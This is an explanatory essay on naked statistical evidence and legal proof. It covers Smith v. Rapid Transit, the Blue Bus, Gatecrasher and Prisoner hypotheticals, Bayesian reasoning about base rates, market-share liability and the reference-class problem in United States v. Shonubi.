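# Naked statistical evidence and whether probabilities alone can ground liability

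## The puzzle and the case behind it

Naked statistical evidence is a frequency in a group, offered as the only proof of a disputed fact about one member of the group or one event. For example, a pedestrian might ask a court to find that a company's bus hit her when her only evidence is that the company runs most of the buses in town. That evidence can make her claim more probable than not, which is roughly what civil courts say they require. Courts have still tended to reject such claims, and most philosophers who have written on the subject think the courts are right, though they disagree about why. The same question arises in tests of AI models, when a developer or regulator has to decide from success rates whether a particular model has a dangerous ability.

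Much of the discussion goes back to a road accident in Winthrop, Massachusetts. At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving east along Main Street when a bus came toward her at about forty miles an hour and forced her to the right, into a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit Inc., relying on its franchise and its timetable to connect it with the bus. The company held the only franchise for a bus line on Main Street, though another line ran elsewhere in Winthrop. Its timetable had buses leaving Winthrop Highlands for Maverick Square, by way of Main Street, at 12:10, 12:45, 1:15 and 2:15, on a thirty-minute run. A bus that left on time at 12:45 would have been halfway through its run at one o'clock, travelling in the opposite direction to Smith, who was heading toward Winthrop Highlands.

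The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, taking the case from the jury because he thought no reasonable jury could find for Smith on that evidence. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld him. Only the ownership of the bus was in dispute at this stage, because the company conceded that, if the bus was its own, a jury should decide whether the driver had been negligent. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, Justice Spalding (1945) called ownership "a matter of conjecture", because a franchise for a bus line did not keep private or chartered buses off the street. He allowed that the mathematical chances perhaps somewhat favoured Smith, but held that this "was not enough".

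He took the rule from a decision five years older, *Sargent v. Massachusetts Accident Co*, in which Justice Lummus (1940) wrote that a plaintiff does not prove a claim by showing that the chances somewhat favour it. For example, a court may not find that an undescribed new car is coloured just because coloured cars outnumber black ones among the current year's models, or that a particular man did not die of cancer just because only a minority of men do. The plaintiff's evidence has to produce "actual belief" in the minds of the tribunal, although some doubts may remain.

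The plaintiff in *Sargent* won. Upham Sargent, aged 21, had set out alone in September 1934 to kayak down the Nottaway River to James Bay, and his parent claimed $5,000 under an accident policy. Nobody saw him die and searchers never found a body, but one local man found his paddle beside a whirlpool that October, and another found part of the kayak under rocks the following May. A government geologist testified that nobody could take a loaded kayak down that river without drowning, but conceded that Sargent might have lost the boat, reached the bank and starved. A majority of the court held that a jury could find accidental drowning on this evidence. So "actual belief" requires neither an eyewitness nor certainty, and general facts can help to produce it. For example, the fact that only three parties were known to have come down the Nottaway safely counted in the plaintiff's favour.

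It is hard to tell from the two opinions whether Smith's evidence was too weak or of the wrong kind. The word "somewhat" suggests it was too weak, as does Spalding's remark that the evidence was "considerably stronger" in earlier cases where plaintiffs had managed to identify a vehicle. The cancer illustration suggests it was of the wrong kind. If only a minority of men die of cancer, the chance that a given man died of something else is above one half and may be far above it, and Lummus rejected the inference without asking how far. Nobody gave the court in *Smith* a percentage, and the record contained no count of chartered or scheduled buses. The draft book chapter *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) points out that nobody put the chance that the bus was private or chartered anywhere near 50 per cent, so Smith seems to have had enough evidence on the ordinary understanding of the civil standard.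 The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later read the decision as requiring evidence causally connected with the accident. The Massachusetts court kept the rule and repeated it almost word for word in 1952 in *Tartas's Case*, a compensation claim over a dock worker's anthrax.

### Three invented cases

Since the real case had no numbers, later writers supplied them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the three examples that recur most often, and credits the first, Blue Bus, to a 1971 article by the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. A bus runs down Mrs Brown. The Blue Bus company owns 80 per cent of the buses in town, and the Red Bus company owns the rest. Mrs Brown was the only witness, and she is colour-blind. Both sides accept everything else in her case, including the driver's negligence and the extent of her injuries. The probability that a Blue Bus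 vehicle hit her is therefore 0.8, but most people who hear the story think she should not win on that figure alone. The number varies between retellings (Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, makes it 75 per cent of the buses on the route), but the exact figure matters little to the puzzle.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the Gatecrasher case in 1977, and *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (Schauer 2021) reprints the passage. The organisers of a rodeo sue a spectator, A, for not paying. They counted 1,000 people on the seats, and both sides agree that only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether A paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501. Cohen thought it "manifestly unjust" that A should lose on that basis. The same reasoning applies to everyone else on the seats, so the organisers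 could sue all 1,000 spectators and win every time, although 499 of them had paid.

Prisoner is a criminal-law version of the problem. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the only guard. One takes no part, and no evidence shows which one. A prosecutor charges one of the prisoners, picked at random, whose probability of guilt is 0.99. The example comes from the legal scholar Charles Nesson. In his original version, as Shaviro (1989) retells it in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, there were 25 prisoners and one hid in a shed during the killing, so the probability was 0.96. Raising the number of prisoners to 100 makes it harder to object that the probability is too low for a criminal conviction. Nesson (1979), in *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, did not think a higher probability would be enough. He held that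 proof beyond a reasonable doubt rules out inferring one person's guilt from an aggregate likelihood alone.

The examples are less alike than their usual grouping suggests. Blue Bus involves a single accident and doubt about who owned the bus, while Gatecrasher involves 501 separate frauds and doubt about whether A, a man in the rodeo seats, committed any of them. Schauer emphasizes this difference. An explanation that works for the bus company may not work for A.

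### Standards of proof as probabilities

These cases are puzzling only if a probability can satisfy a court. A standard of proof fixes how strong the evidence must be for a verdict. In most civil cases the standard is preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities, and in criminal cases it is proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Some American civil proceedings with especially serious consequences, such as involuntary hospital commitment, use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence". The difference between the civil and criminal standards can decide a case. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and the victim's family later won a civil suit against him over the same killing.

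Judges have mostly described these standards in words, and inconsistently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts have equated proof beyond a reasonable doubt with "moral certainty", but have also warned against defining it at all, reasoning that jurors already know what a doubt is. Legal probabilism is the view that each standard is, or should be modelled as, a probability threshold: above 0.5 for preponderance, perhaps 0.75 to 0.8 for clear and convincing evidence, and somewhere around 0.9 or 0.95 for reasonable doubt. It remains a minority view among legal scholars. Its argument for these thresholds starts from the two mistakes a court can make.

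A court can find against a defendant who did nothing wrong, or it can let off a defendant who did. Let *p* be the probability, on all the evidence, that the defendant did it. A verdict against the defendant is mistaken with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 1 − *p* multiplied by the cost of wrongly finding against someone. A verdict for the defendant is mistaken with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *p* multiplied by the cost of wrongly letting someone off. The court should find against the defendant when doing so has the lower expected cost. Write *r* for the first cost divided by the second, that is, for how many times worse it is to burden an innocent defendant than to release a responsible one. The condition then becomes

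*p* / (1 − *p*) > *r*, or equivalently *p* > *r* / (1 + *r*).

In an ordinary civil suit, it is hard to see why wrongly taking $1,000 from a bus company is worse than wrongly denying $1,000 to an injured pedestrian. The two errors are equally bad, so *r* is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 0.9. Shaviro's figure of nineteen times gives 0.95.

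The three cases meet these thresholds, though Gatecrasher only just does. If either error costs one unit, a verdict against the Blue Bus company has an expected cost of 0.2, and a verdict in its favour has an expected cost of 0.8. For the rodeo spectator, the figures are 0.499 and 0.501. In the prison yard case, conviction has the lower expected cost unless a false conviction is at least 99 times as bad as a false acquittal. Shaviro argues that if 0.8 is the only reasonable estimate in the bus case, the judge should direct a verdict for the plaintiff rather than leave the matter to the jury. The judge in *Smith* directed a verdict for the defendant.

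The derivation counts the harm of mistaken verdicts but ignores the benefits of correct ones. It also implies that the threshold should rise with the seriousness of the charge, which not everyone accepts. And it does not fix the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, though people often want it to. With a threshold of 0.9, at most a tenth of convictions should be mistaken in expectation, but how many guilty defendants go free for each innocent one convicted depends on the strength of the cases that reach the courts. Some writers accept degrees of belief but reject the threshold. Abrams, in *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors*, argues that reasonable doubt concerns both the juror's own degrees of belief and others that the juror does not share but would find reasonable.

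The threshold matters so much because verdicts are nearly always all or nothing. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* describes how a statistician might instead make the company pay $800 if Mrs Brown's injuries cost her $1,000 and the probability is 0.8. Courts rarely do this. A plaintiff who would recover nothing at a probability of 0.49 recovers her full damages at 0.51.

In the bus case, four statements each look true but conflict. The civil standard is a probability above one half; the probability in Blue Bus is 0.8; evidence that meets the standard is enough for a verdict; and the Blue Bus company should not have to pay. Resolving the puzzle requires giving up at least one of them.

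### The bus share and the witness

The share of buses that a company owns is a base rate, meaning the share of a group that has some feature, known before anyone learns anything about the individual case. Bayes' rule says how to combine a base rate with evidence about the case. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 0.8 becomes odds of 4 to 1:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

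The prior odds are the odds on the claim before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

In an example with figures from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, blood at the scene matches the defendant's. A match is practically certain if he left the blood and has a 5 per cent chance if he did not, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. If the probability that he was the source was 1 per cent before the test, the odds were 1 to 99. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 20 to 99, or a probability of about 0.17. The same answer comes from counting people. Among 100 people who might have left the blood, the one who did will match, and so will about five of the other 99, so a man who matches has roughly a one in six chance of being the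 source. Someone who concludes from the 5 per cent figure that the defendant is 95 per cent likely to be the source has left out the base rate.

In Blue Bus, the base rate alone sets the odds at 4 to 1, and the court hears no evidence about this particular bus that could change them.

In a contrasting case, each company owns half the town's buses, and a passer-by who saw the accident says that the bus was blue. Tests in similar light show that he names the right colour 70 per cent of the time, whichever colour it is. The likelihood ratio is 0.7 divided by 0.3, or about 2.3, and since the prior odds are even, the probability that the bus was blue is 0.7. A jury that believed him could find against the Blue Bus company, and hardly anyone would think the verdict improper. Yet the chance of a mistake is 30 per cent, against 20 per cent in the statistical case, which courts would reject. Schauer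 asks why the law accepts verdicts that rest on fallible eyewitnesses but refuses verdicts that rest on statistics with a better chance of being right. Nesson had asked much the same about his prison yard, wondering why judges would throw out the "starkly numerical case" but let a jury hear cases built on self-serving testimony, even when the calculable likelihood of guilt was far lower.

The 70 and 80 per cent figures are different kinds of number. The 80 per cent is already a probability that the bus was blue, while the 70 per cent is a rate of accuracy, which must be combined with a base rate to give a probability about the bus. In the original town, where 80 of every 100 buses are blue, the passer-by's report that the bus was blue raises the probability from 0.8 to about 0.9. If he says that it was red, the probability that it was blue falls to about 0.63. A court that followed the arithmetic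 would then hold the Blue Bus company liable against the word of the only eyewitness, while a court that disregarded the fleet sizes would hold the Red Bus company liable, although the probability that the bus was red is only about 0.37.

Real witnesses also have no stated accuracy rate. Lawyers cross-examine them, and a jury may trust a particular witness more or less than the average. Shaviro suspected that the missing figure partly explains why people view the two kinds of evidence differently. In the prison yard case, the risk of convicting an innocent man is known to be 4 per cent, whereas with an eyewitness the risk may be just as large but nobody can state it. He did not think that the visibility of the risk could matter much morally, though he granted that the intuition that it does was stubborn.

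### Sufficiency and admissibility

The dispute is about whether a body of evidence is sufficient for a verdict. The test for admissibility, which determines whether the court may hear the evidence at all, is separate and much easier to pass. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and relevant evidence is generally admissible. A judge may still exclude it if, for example, it would waste time or unfairly prejudice the jury.

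In an influential account, the legal scholar Richard Lempert treats evidence as relevant whenever its likelihood ratio differs from 1. *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives his example. The blood at the scene is type A, as is the blood of the accused and of half the suspect population. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, so a jury may hear about the match, but nobody would convict on it alone. If ten people were equally likely, before the test, to have left the blood, the match raises the probability that the accused left it from 0.1 to about 0.18.

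Smith lost because Spalding held that the franchise and the timetable could not support a verdict. Both were in evidence, and he did not suggest that they should have been excluded. Someone who agrees with him can therefore still want juries to hear about market shares. In the town where 80 of every 100 buses are blue, that share adds a good deal to the case of a plaintiff who also has a shaky witness. *People v. Collins*, the 1968 California decision often discussed alongside *Smith*, was decided on a different ground, that a prosecutor had unsoundly multiplied frequencies in front of a jury.

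The distinction also allows a legal system to reject verdicts based on bare statistics without giving up probability thresholds. Ross notes that a legal system could make such statistics inadmissible, or admit them but declare them legally insufficient on their own. Either rule would apply before anyone compared the evidence with the standard of proof, so the standard could remain a number. The rule would still need a justification, since in a case like Blue Bus it would require the court to choose the verdict that is more likely to be wrong.

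## The view that a high enough probability is proof

Some legal probabilists hold that the Blue Bus company should pay. They keep the threshold and the figure of 0.8, and give up the intuition that a verdict against it would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this response revisionist, and few writers have defended it. Larry Laudan and David Papineau treat the preference for witnesses over statistics as an unwarranted bias. Jonathan Koehler and Daniel Shaviro argued in 1990 that relying more on statistics would make verdicts more accurate overall. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan offer a qualified defence. They suggest that people may judge statistical evidence differently in realistic cases than in invented ones, and that a threshold can vary with the stakes, so nobody has to apply a number mechanically.

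Revisionists think statistics differ less from other evidence than they appear to. Krauss's *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence* quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who wrote in 1987: "All evidence is probabilistic—statistical evidence merely explicitly so". A jury that believes an eyewitness relies on some sense of how often people in his position are right. A fingerprint examiner who declares a match relies on the rarity of the ridge patterns, which researchers have tried to quantify. If they succeed, examiners could testify that a stranger's print would match once in so many thousand. A court that refused to convict on statistics would then have to reject a comparison that it accepts today as an expert's opinion.

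Traditional evidence is also often wrong. Eyewitnesses misremember, and what fingerprint examiners know about a case can sway their judgement. In Prisoner, the probability of guilt is 99 per cent. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, doubts that many eyewitness accounts are that reliable, yet courts sometimes convict on the word of one witness.

Krauss starts from a presumption that courts should give all relevant evidence its due, though other considerations can outweigh it. For example, American courts exclude some reliable evidence that the police obtained unlawfully, to deter police misconduct. But the Supreme Court acknowledges the "substantial social costs" of that rule, whereas Krauss thinks that opponents of statistical verdicts rarely mention the harm their own rule does to injured plaintiffs and victims of crime. He sets aside most objections about fairness and incentives,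 and quotes Koehler and Shaviro's own caveat that whether courts should use more statistics depends on how much weight one gives to aims other than accuracy.

English appeal judges have raised a more basic objection. In *Nulty v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), Lord Justice Toulson said that nobody can properly speak of a 25 per cent chance that something has happened, because either it has or it has not. In *Probability reasoning in judicial fact-finding*, Hunt and Mostyn (2019), a statistician and a High Court judge, reply with the example of a coin that is tossed and then covered before anyone sees it. The coin has already landed, but a person who has not looked should still give heads a probability of one half, because the probability describes that person's degree of belief.

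Hunt and Mostyn also show how a judge can go wrong by ignoring the arithmetic. In a 2014 case, Mostyn had to decide whether a mother had deliberately turned off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen. A student nurse might have turned it off by accident, or nobody might have touched it. Counsel asked him to decide first whether someone had turned it off, and then who. Mostyn supposed, for illustration, a 55 per cent probability that someone had, and a 60 per cent probability that, if so, it was the student. Because each figure exceeds 50 per cent, deciding in stages leads to a finding against the student. But the probability that the student did it is only 0.55 × 0.6, or 0.33, so that finding would be about twice as likely to be false as true. Mostyn had a stake in the argument, since the Court of Appeal had criticised another judge for reasoning as he had. He and Hunt also stop short of legal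 probabilism, because they do not think that probability alone defines fact-finding.

### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that buses injure 100 pedestrians in the town where the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the buses, and that no other evidence shows whose bus was involved in any of the accidents. On average, blue buses will have caused 80 of them. A court that always holds the company liable therefore makes about 20 mistakes, while one that never does makes about 80. A court that compromised by holding the company liable for 80 of the accidents, picked at random, would make more mistakes than if it always found the company liable. It would be wrong in about 16 of those 80 cases and 16 of the other 20, for a total of 32.

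Siding with the more probable account always carries the smaller risk of a mistake, so a threshold of 0.5 minimizes the expected number of mistakes across any mixture of strong and weak cases.

The argument has very different force in the other two examples. If the rodeo organisers sued all 1,000 spectators, finding against every one would produce 499 mistakes and finding for every one would produce 501, so a court would gain two correct verdicts by ruling against the whole crowd. In the prison yard, convicting all 100 prisoners produces one mistake and acquitting them all produces 99. But a criminal court treats a false conviction as much worse than a false acquittal, so it does not aim to minimise the total number of mistakes. Setting the threshold above 0.99 would block the convictions, but few cases built on eyewitnesses would then pass either.

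All these counts assume that the stated frequency is the right one to use. Critics who point to missing evidence or to the choice of reference class reject that assumption.

### A witness who says the bus was red

The hardest case for the view is one in which statistics and a witness disagree. Suppose that the passer-by who names the right colour 70 per cent of the time sees all 100 accidents. He wrongly reports "red" in 24 of the 80 accidents that blue buses caused, and correctly reports "red" in 14 of the 20 that red buses caused. The bus was therefore blue in 24 of the 38 accidents he reports as red, which gives the probability of 0.63.

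The table compares three rules the court might follow in all 100 accidents, counting only whether its verdict on the Blue Bus company is right.

| Rule | Company wrongly pays | Company wrongly escapes | Total mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Always hold the Blue Bus company liable | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Never hold it liable | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Follow the witness | 6 | 24 | 30 |

Even when the witness says "red", the probability stays above one half, so his report is relevant evidence but cannot change the verdict. He would have to be right more than 80 per cent of the time to change it, because only then would the likelihood ratio of his report exceed the prior odds of 4 to 1.

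If the figures are firm, a legal probabilist should accept a verdict against the Blue Bus company even when the witness says "red". Following the witness instead would produce 24 mistakes in the 38 disputed accidents rather than 14, and the case for the threshold was that it avoids mistakes. Consistency also supports the verdict, because ignoring the base rate in the earlier blood-match example would have been a plain error that harmed the defendant. Anyone who insists on base rates there but sets them aside for the bus company has to explain the difference. They might answer that the base rate only weakened the evidence against the defendant in the blood case, whereas it supplies all the evidence against the bus company.

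The probabilist can make the result easier to accept by doubting the figures. Jurors who have watched a lawyer cross-examine this particular witness may reasonably think him more than 70 per cent reliable, and the company's share of the fleet may be a poor guide to which buses use that street at that hour. In a real trial, either doubt could be enough to reverse the verdict. But neither is an objection to the rule, and someone who would still find the verdict wrong if both figures were beyond dispute has a reason to reject legal probabilism.

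Under the rule, the Red Bus company also never pays, even though it caused 20 of the accidents and the witness correctly identified its buses in 14 of them. If each injury costs $1,000, the Blue Bus company pays $100,000 when it caused only $80,000 of the harm, and a count of total mistakes leaves out which company bears them.

### What a trial owes one defendant

The company's lawyer could object that a court tries one accident at a time, and that a low rate of error over 100 trials benefits the public but gives this defendant no reason to accept this verdict. Under the first rule in the table, only 20 per cent of all verdicts are wrong, but the company loses every case in which it is innocent, which means all 20 of the accidents that red buses caused. If the court followed the witness, the company would lose six of those 20 cases.

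Tribe, the legal scholar behind the Blue Bus example, raised a related objection. He thought it intrinsically immoral for a juror to condemn a man while telling himself that there is a one in twenty chance the man is innocent, and that the public's safety is worth the risk.

Probabilists reply that any standard short of certainty carries such risks, and that a juror who convicts on an eyewitness's word takes them too, without putting a number on them. Krauss adds that people who might face a wrongful conviction would presumably care how probable it was. He sees no reason for them to prefer a standard based on how easily the mistake could have happened, as some philosophers propose, if that standard led to more mistakes.

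The plaintiff is an individual as well. If a court never accepts bare statistics, a pedestrian injured by a blue bus loses every time, just as the innocent company loses every time under the opposite rule. Where there is no witness, neither rule lets the verdict depend on whose bus it was, and one of the two parties must bear the loss. The company's complaint is real, but civil law treats the two losses as equally bad, so the company needs a further reason why it should win. This reply is much weaker in the prison yard case, because criminal law deliberately favours the accused, and the prosecutor cannot claim to suffer from a mistaken acquittal as the one innocent prisoner would suffer from a conviction.

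### Joining statistics together

Ross tries to weaken the opposing intuition by adding more statistics. In his version of Blue Bus, the Blue Company runs 75 per cent of the buses on the route and the Red Company runs the rest. An investigator finds fresh tyre marks from the bus that caused the accident, and everyone agrees that only one brand of tyre could have made them. According to an insurance form, 90 per cent of Blue buses have that brand, but only 5 per cent of Red buses do. The police also find a hubcap on the road, of a kind found on 96 per cent of Blue buses and 2 per cent of Red ones. Ross thinks the evidence is still statistical, but that it now seems much less reasonable to deny the pedestrian compensation.

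The prior odds are 3 to 1. The tyre has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 divided by 0.05, or 18, and the hubcap has one of 0.96 divided by 0.02, or 48. If the two features are independent within each fleet, the odds become 3 × 18 × 48, or 2,592 to 1. The assumption of independence needs checking, because the prosecutor in *People v. Collins* went wrong by multiplying figures for features that tend to occur together. But even if every Red bus with the hubcap also had the tyre, the odds would be at least 129 to 1, a probability above 0.99.

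Ross gives a similar criminal example. Grainy film shows 99 of 100 prisoners killing a guard, and all 100 then escape. The police recapture one of them, whose DNA matches the main profile on a knife used in the murder. The chance of a random match is one in ten million. Ross finds it far-fetched to say that a jury could not convict. Yet someone who rejects statistical verdicts on principle would apparently have to say that a jury could not, however many further matches the police found.

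An opponent can answer that the statistical evidence in these cases is no longer naked. The bus that hit the pedestrian left the tyre marks, and somebody who handled the knife left the DNA, so both are trace evidence, even though a court needs frequencies to interpret them. It is hard to build an example without trace evidence. Further figures about the Blue Company, such as its share of the buses at that hour or its share of past accidents, would refine the first statistic and could not simply be multiplied with it. Ross's cases show that a court can properly rely on frequencies to connect evidence with a defendant, but they leave open whether it could rely on frequencies alone.

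His own explanation for the change in intuition is psychological. Jurors tend to organise evidence into a story, and a bus that skids and sheds a hubcap makes a better story than a market share. To believe that the bus was red, they would also have to imagine several coincidences in a row. Neither fact has much to do with how probable the story is. The philosopher John Hawthorne noticed that people similarly claim to know that they will not win the New York lottery every year for thirty years, but will not claim to know that they will lose a single enormous lottery with the same odds.

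Ross concludes that the appeal of the joined cases may be a bias. If so, someone who rejects bare statistics could dismiss it. But the same bias may explain the original preference for a witness over a market share, because an eyewitness also provides a vivid story. Ross considers one defence of that preference, that courts have a reason to respect how evidence strikes people because they need the public's confidence, but he does not find it wholly satisfying. If he is right, the joined cases support legal probabilism mainly by weakening the evidence against it, which consists largely of intuitions about cases like Blue Bus.

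### Justice to the injured party

A separate argument depends less on intuitions about evidence. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, confines it to civil law. Sometimes a court knows that one of a known group of people wrongfully caused a harm, but nobody can find out which one. A rule against bare statistics decides every such case for the defendants.

He draws on two groups of real cases. Many workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, had breathed the dust while working for several careless employers. Doctors thought at the time that a single fibre could cause the disease, so no worker could show which employer was responsible. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords allowed such claims, and Lord Bingham reasoned that denying the victims redress would be a much greater injustice than making a careless employer pay. In the United States, women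 developed cancer because their mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy, and decades later they could not tell which company had made the pills. The California court in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) made the manufacturers pay in proportion to their market shares.

Ross defends these results partly as corrective justice, which requires a wrongdoer to repair the harm it has done to another. Over many claims, payment by market share makes each company pay for roughly the harm it caused, whereas dismissing the claims leaves that harm unrepaired. He also appeals to distributive justice, since the money moves from large companies to sick and often poor people.

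In the asbestos and drug cases, every employer and drug company had been negligent, but in Blue Bus only one of the bus companies was, so a court that made both pay would be sure to make one pay that had done nothing wrong. Ross gives two reasons for making both pay anyway. If the companies run their buses to similar standards, they expose pedestrians to similar risks, and luck largely determines which of them has the accident. Both could also have fitted trackers to their buses, so they share responsibility for the lack of better evidence. Either company could avoid paying by showing that its standards were higher.

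With fleet shares of 65 and 35 per cent and damages of $1,000, Ross would have the Blue Bus company pay $650 and the Red Bus company $350. If the bus was blue, the Red Bus company wrongly loses $350; if it was red, the Blue Bus company wrongly loses $650. Ross points out that both sums are smaller than the $1,000 that the pedestrian loses if the court dismisses her claim. But in a single accident, a full verdict against the Blue Bus company has a lower expected wrongful loss (0.35 × $1,000, or $350) than splitting the damages ($455). Splitting is fairer over many accidents, because each company pays for about what it caused.

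For this reason the argument helps legal probabilism less than it might seem. A company that made a tenth of the DES on the market pays a tenth of the damages, although it probably did not make the pills that harmed any particular plaintiff. The company pays on statistical evidence, but no court has found that it more likely than not caused the plaintiff's cancer.

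## The view that the stated probability cannot be trusted

Anyone who would hold the Blue Bus company liable has to accept the probability of 0.8. Some writers who also think about proof in terms of probability doubt that a court should accept this figure when its only evidence is the sizes of the two fleets. If they are right, the intuition against liability is consistent with the 0.5 threshold, because the evidence never met that threshold.

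### Evidence that the plaintiff did not bring

The legal scholar David Kaye argued in 1979 that a case that rests only on a statistic should make a court suspicious. A bus accident usually leaves other evidence, such as a passenger who felt the impact or a dented bus. A plaintiff who offers none may not have looked for it, or may have found that it pointed to the other company. Kaye therefore thought the court should lower its probability that the defendant's bus caused the accident.

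The adjustment can be large enough to change the verdict. Suppose a pedestrian hit by a blue bus would find further evidence four times in five, and so would come to court with only the fleet sizes 20 per cent of the time. A pedestrian hit by a red bus who sued the Blue Bus company anyway would always have only the fleet sizes. The lack of further evidence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which lowers the odds that the bus was blue from 4:1 to 0.8:1, a probability of 0.44. If further evidence turned up only half the time, the probability would be 0.67 and the plaintiff would still win. Kaye's argument therefore depends on how easily the plaintiff could have found better evidence. It can also work against the company, which knows which of its buses were out that night and may have withheld that information.

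Dale Nance, another scholar of evidence, argued in 2016 that a court should not hold a defendant liable when evidence one would reasonably expect is missing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument fits Blue Bus, where the missing evidence may well be the plaintiff's fault, much better than Gatecrasher or Prisoner, where the lack of evidence is stipulated in the example.

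At the rodeo, nobody issued tickets, so no better evidence exists. Its absence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that A did not pay stays at 0.501. One could still argue that the organisers deserve to lose because they ran the gate carelessly, but their carelessness does not make it more likely that A paid.

Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, suspect that readers do not really accept such stipulations. People who are told that no further evidence exists about the prison yard may still wonder about video footage, which may be why they hesitate to convict. If so, the intuition is a reasonable response to a slightly different case, and it is a stronger objection to verdicts in real trials than in the invented ones.

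### The heroin on seven earlier trips

A frequency also has to come from some group, and every person belongs to many groups. If 3 per cent of smokers have lung cancer and 0.1 per cent of people who exercise regularly have it, neither figure gives the risk for a smoker who exercises regularly. The group used to estimate the probability in an individual case is called the reference class, and the difficulty of choosing one is called the reference class problem. Lawyers know this problem mainly from a case about the sentencing of a heroin smuggler.

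Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian, collected tolls at the George Washington Bridge for $12,000 a year. On 10 December 1991 he flew from Lagos to New York, where customs officers at Kennedy Airport noticed him scanning the hall instead of looking for his luggage. Over the next two days he passed 103 balloons. A chemist picked four at random, found a heroin mixture in each, and multiplied their average weight by 103 to estimate a total of 427.4 grams. A jury convicted him of importing heroin and of possessing it with intent to distribute.

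The conviction covered only that trip, but the federal sentencing guidelines also counted drugs from related conduct that no jury had considered. Shonubi's passport and absences from work indicated that he had made seven earlier trips, and he could not explain how he had paid for them. The judge, Jack Weinstein, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight to get 3,419.2 grams and sentenced him to 151 months in prison. The guideline range for the last trip alone was 78 to 97 months. In 1993 the appeals court agreed that he had smuggled heroin on all eight trips, but sent the case back because it wanted "specific evidence" of the quantities, such as drug records, admissions or live testimony.

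The government's statistical expert, David Boyum, then obtained the weight of the heroin that customs officers had recovered from each of 117 Nigerian swallowers caught at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last trips. The average was 432.1 grams. Boyum had a computer draw seven of the 117 weights at random, add them up, and repeat this 100,000 times. He concluded that it was 99 per cent probable that Shonubi had carried more than 2,090.2 grams on the seven earlier trips.

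In *United States v. Shonubi*, Weinstein (1995) set out the defence's three objections. Statistics about other smugglers could not prove what Shonubi had carried. Smugglers probably learn to swallow more with each trip, so his early loads may have been small. And customs officers may catch heavily loaded smugglers more often, in which case the 117 were not typical.

Weinstein had also appointed his own panel of experts. One of them, David Schum, divided a pound of powdered sugar among 103 balloons, considered what it would be like to swallow them, and concluded that the defence was right that couriers learn to swallow more with practice. He supposed that Shonubi had started with the smallest of the 117 loads and worked up to 427.4 grams. Depending on how fast he learned, he would have carried 1,930 or 1,479 grams over all eight trips, and so about 1,503 or 1,052 grams over the first seven.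 Both seven-trip totals are far below the amount that Boyum was 99 per cent sure Shonubi had exceeded. Boyum's method also mixed light and heavy loads from different couriers in every draw of seven, whereas a courier who carried little on one trip may have carried little on all of them.

The panel agreed with the defence that the figures for other smugglers were not enough alone, but thought that, combined with the other evidence, they supported a total of at least 1,000 grams. Weinstein found that the total was between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. With the increase for perjury that the appeal court had required, Shonubi's sentence was again 151 months.

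The appeal court reversed the trial judge a second time. Newman (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, accepted that the customs records "arguably provided some basis for an estimate", but held that they showed what 117 other people had done, whereas the court had asked for evidence of what Shonubi had done. Newman ordered a sentence based on the 427.4 grams alone. The trial court's last opinion in *United States v. Shonubi* put the bottom of the new sentencing range at 97 months, including the increase for perjury.

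Newman had to explain why the court trusted an estimate of the contents of 103 balloons based on four of them. He noted that Shonubi had never challenged the estimate on appeal, that it concerned the crime he was convicted of, and that the four balloons were his own. The defence's statistician, Michael Finkelstein, added that the chemist had drawn the four balloons at random, whereas neither the 117 smugglers nor the eighth trip was a random sample. Finkelstein's reason seems the best of the four. Newman's third seems weaker, because multiplying the last load by eight also relied on Shonubi's own conduct, and the court had rejected that too.

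The ruling supports a general ban on statistics less strongly than it may appear to. Newman demanded specific evidence because the guidelines, unusually, punished conduct as severely as the crime itself even when no jury had considered that conduct. The court has also continued to accept some estimates. As *United States v. Persaud* records, it approved an estimate of the marijuana in unseized boxes based on the weight of seized ones. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Pauling* (2019) requires either specific evidence of the quantity or evidence from which a jury can logically approximate it, and cites the four balloons with approval.

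### Smugglers or toll collectors

*Is it a crime to belong to a reference class* (Colyvan, Regan and Ferson 2001) used the case to argue that Boyum's choice of group needed a defence. Shonubi was a heroin smuggler on the route from Nigeria, but he was also a toll collector at the George Washington Bridge, and the average toll collector presumably brings in no heroin. The choice of group raises the same question in the rodeo case. A belongs to the group of people in the seats, but he may also belong to a group of people who have never trespassed, or of people who have done so repeatedly.

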